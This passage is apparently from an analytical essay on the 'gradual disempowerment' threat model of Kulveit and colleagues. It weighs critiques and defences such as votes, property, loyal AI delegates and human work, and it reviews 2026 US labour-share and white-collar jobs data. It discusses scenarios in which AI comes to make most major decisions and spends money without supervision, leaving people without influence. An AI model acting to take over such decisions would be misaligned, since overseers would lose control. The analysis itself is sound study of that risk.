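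Corrections could plausibly fail in these ways, but the same connections can also help them succeed, as when the Montreal Protocol changed what chemical companies could profitably sell. A backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped decide the American midterm elections in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how strong any of the connections are, so we can't tell from their argument how likely the bad outcome is. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control to AI and die out as a result. That estimate is his personal judgement and doesn't come from a model.

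*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that both assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a large assumption, because companies that build AI need investors, power stations and paying customers, and mass unemployment could deprive them of all three, even before angry voters closed any data centres. The objection is weakest if the change is slow enough that no single step provokes a revolt, or if AI that companies have already built can replace most workers.

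*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the scenario as a flowchart from capable AI, through lost jobs, to people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection has to come late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. The tax calculation supports this, since losing wages leads to hunger only if nobody redistributes the gains.

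### Votes, property and loyal AI

Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that people lose their power when nobody needs their work. Most have stopped working and depend on the state for much of their income, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners have allies among workers, who hope to be pensioners themselves one day and who staff the courts, the police and the polling stations. If AI did those jobs, people without work would have fewer allies in those institutions.

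Property could protect people too. If the workers in the example owned 22% of the capital, their profits would make up for their lost wages without government help. But the richest tenth of Americans own close to nine-tenths of the shares held by American households. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the writer Beren Millidge, who argues that capital doesn't preserve power when the economy changes quickly. England's landowners were in a very strong position when the industrial revolution began, and they lost it to entrepreneurs. This took generations, though, and the landowners remained comfortable, so their history is better evidence that people could lose influence than that they could lose the means to live.

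Another possible defence is AI that is loyal to its user. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs to build such models, and the company has since joined the AI developer Thinking Machines, according to *Luke Drago*, a profile by the AI safety research programme MATS. A loyal AI could read a long bill overnight or help a million tenants act together. But it couldn't negotiate a wage of $20 an hour for someone whose employer can get the same work from a machine for $5. It would therefore be more useful for keeping power than for regaining it, which is a reason to build it soon.

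Finally, there may always be work for people. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. The jobs estimate is a reasonable answer to someone who expects mass unemployment by 2030, but it doesn't settle what would happen if AI could eventually do almost everything.

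Economists make the more general argument that people will still find work even if AI is better at every task, because there won't be enough computing power to do all the work. But the work left for people might pay very little. If AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2 of chips and electricity, no employer has to pay an accountant more than $2 for it. Horses and mules could still do plenty of useful work in 1960, but the United States had only about 3 million of them, down from more than 25 million around 1915.

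Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, and customers sometimes want a human to do the work. People still pay to watch humans play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. They could also keep wanting human nurses, teachers and priests. But for wages to stay at 60 in an economy of 200, spending on human work would have to equal 30% of all income, and the owners would have to do much of that spending.

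### The labour market in late 2026

Labour's share of income in American businesses outside farming was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). At that share, workers would now earn 21% more from the same output. These figures fit poorly with Kulveit and colleagues' statement that labour's share of American output has been remarkably stable for over a century, though they used a broader measure.

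Most of the fall in labour's share of income happened before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. AI may have contributed to the latest drop without replacing anyone, because a chip maker's huge profits lower labour's share even if every worker keeps the same job and pay.

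A wider measure, which covers the whole economy but excludes the earnings of the self-employed, has also reached a low, with pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This year could be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Pay can rise even when its share falls, but hourly wages rose only 3% over the year to November while prices rose about 3.7%, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The energy crisis may explain some of that gap.

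Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, but that is weak evidence that the economy still needs people. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and Rainey explains that the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce. People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. The workforce has shrunk by a million in a year, possibly because employers need fewer people, but retirement and lower immigration could also cause that. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers have stopped adding jobs because there is almost nobody left to hire.

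The clearest warning comes from office work. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the missing jobs to companies not hiring people, rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3–8% below its recent average, while the share across the whole economy barely changed.

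This is what one would expect if companies were automating their most junior jobs first, but the researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced many people with it. A Cleveland Fed study summarised by All4Ed (2026) found that young graduates' chances of finding a job had already been declining for decades. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, according to Reuters, though he warned that this could change quickly.

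Employment figures, however good, wouldn't refute Kulveit and colleagues. In the simple model they use, wages rise at first, because AI makes people more productive at the remaining tasks, and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. They therefore suggest also tracking how much money AI spends without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions it makes, among other measures. Unemployment could stay at 4% while companies handed most of those decisions to AI, and it could reach 10% in a recession unrelated to AI.
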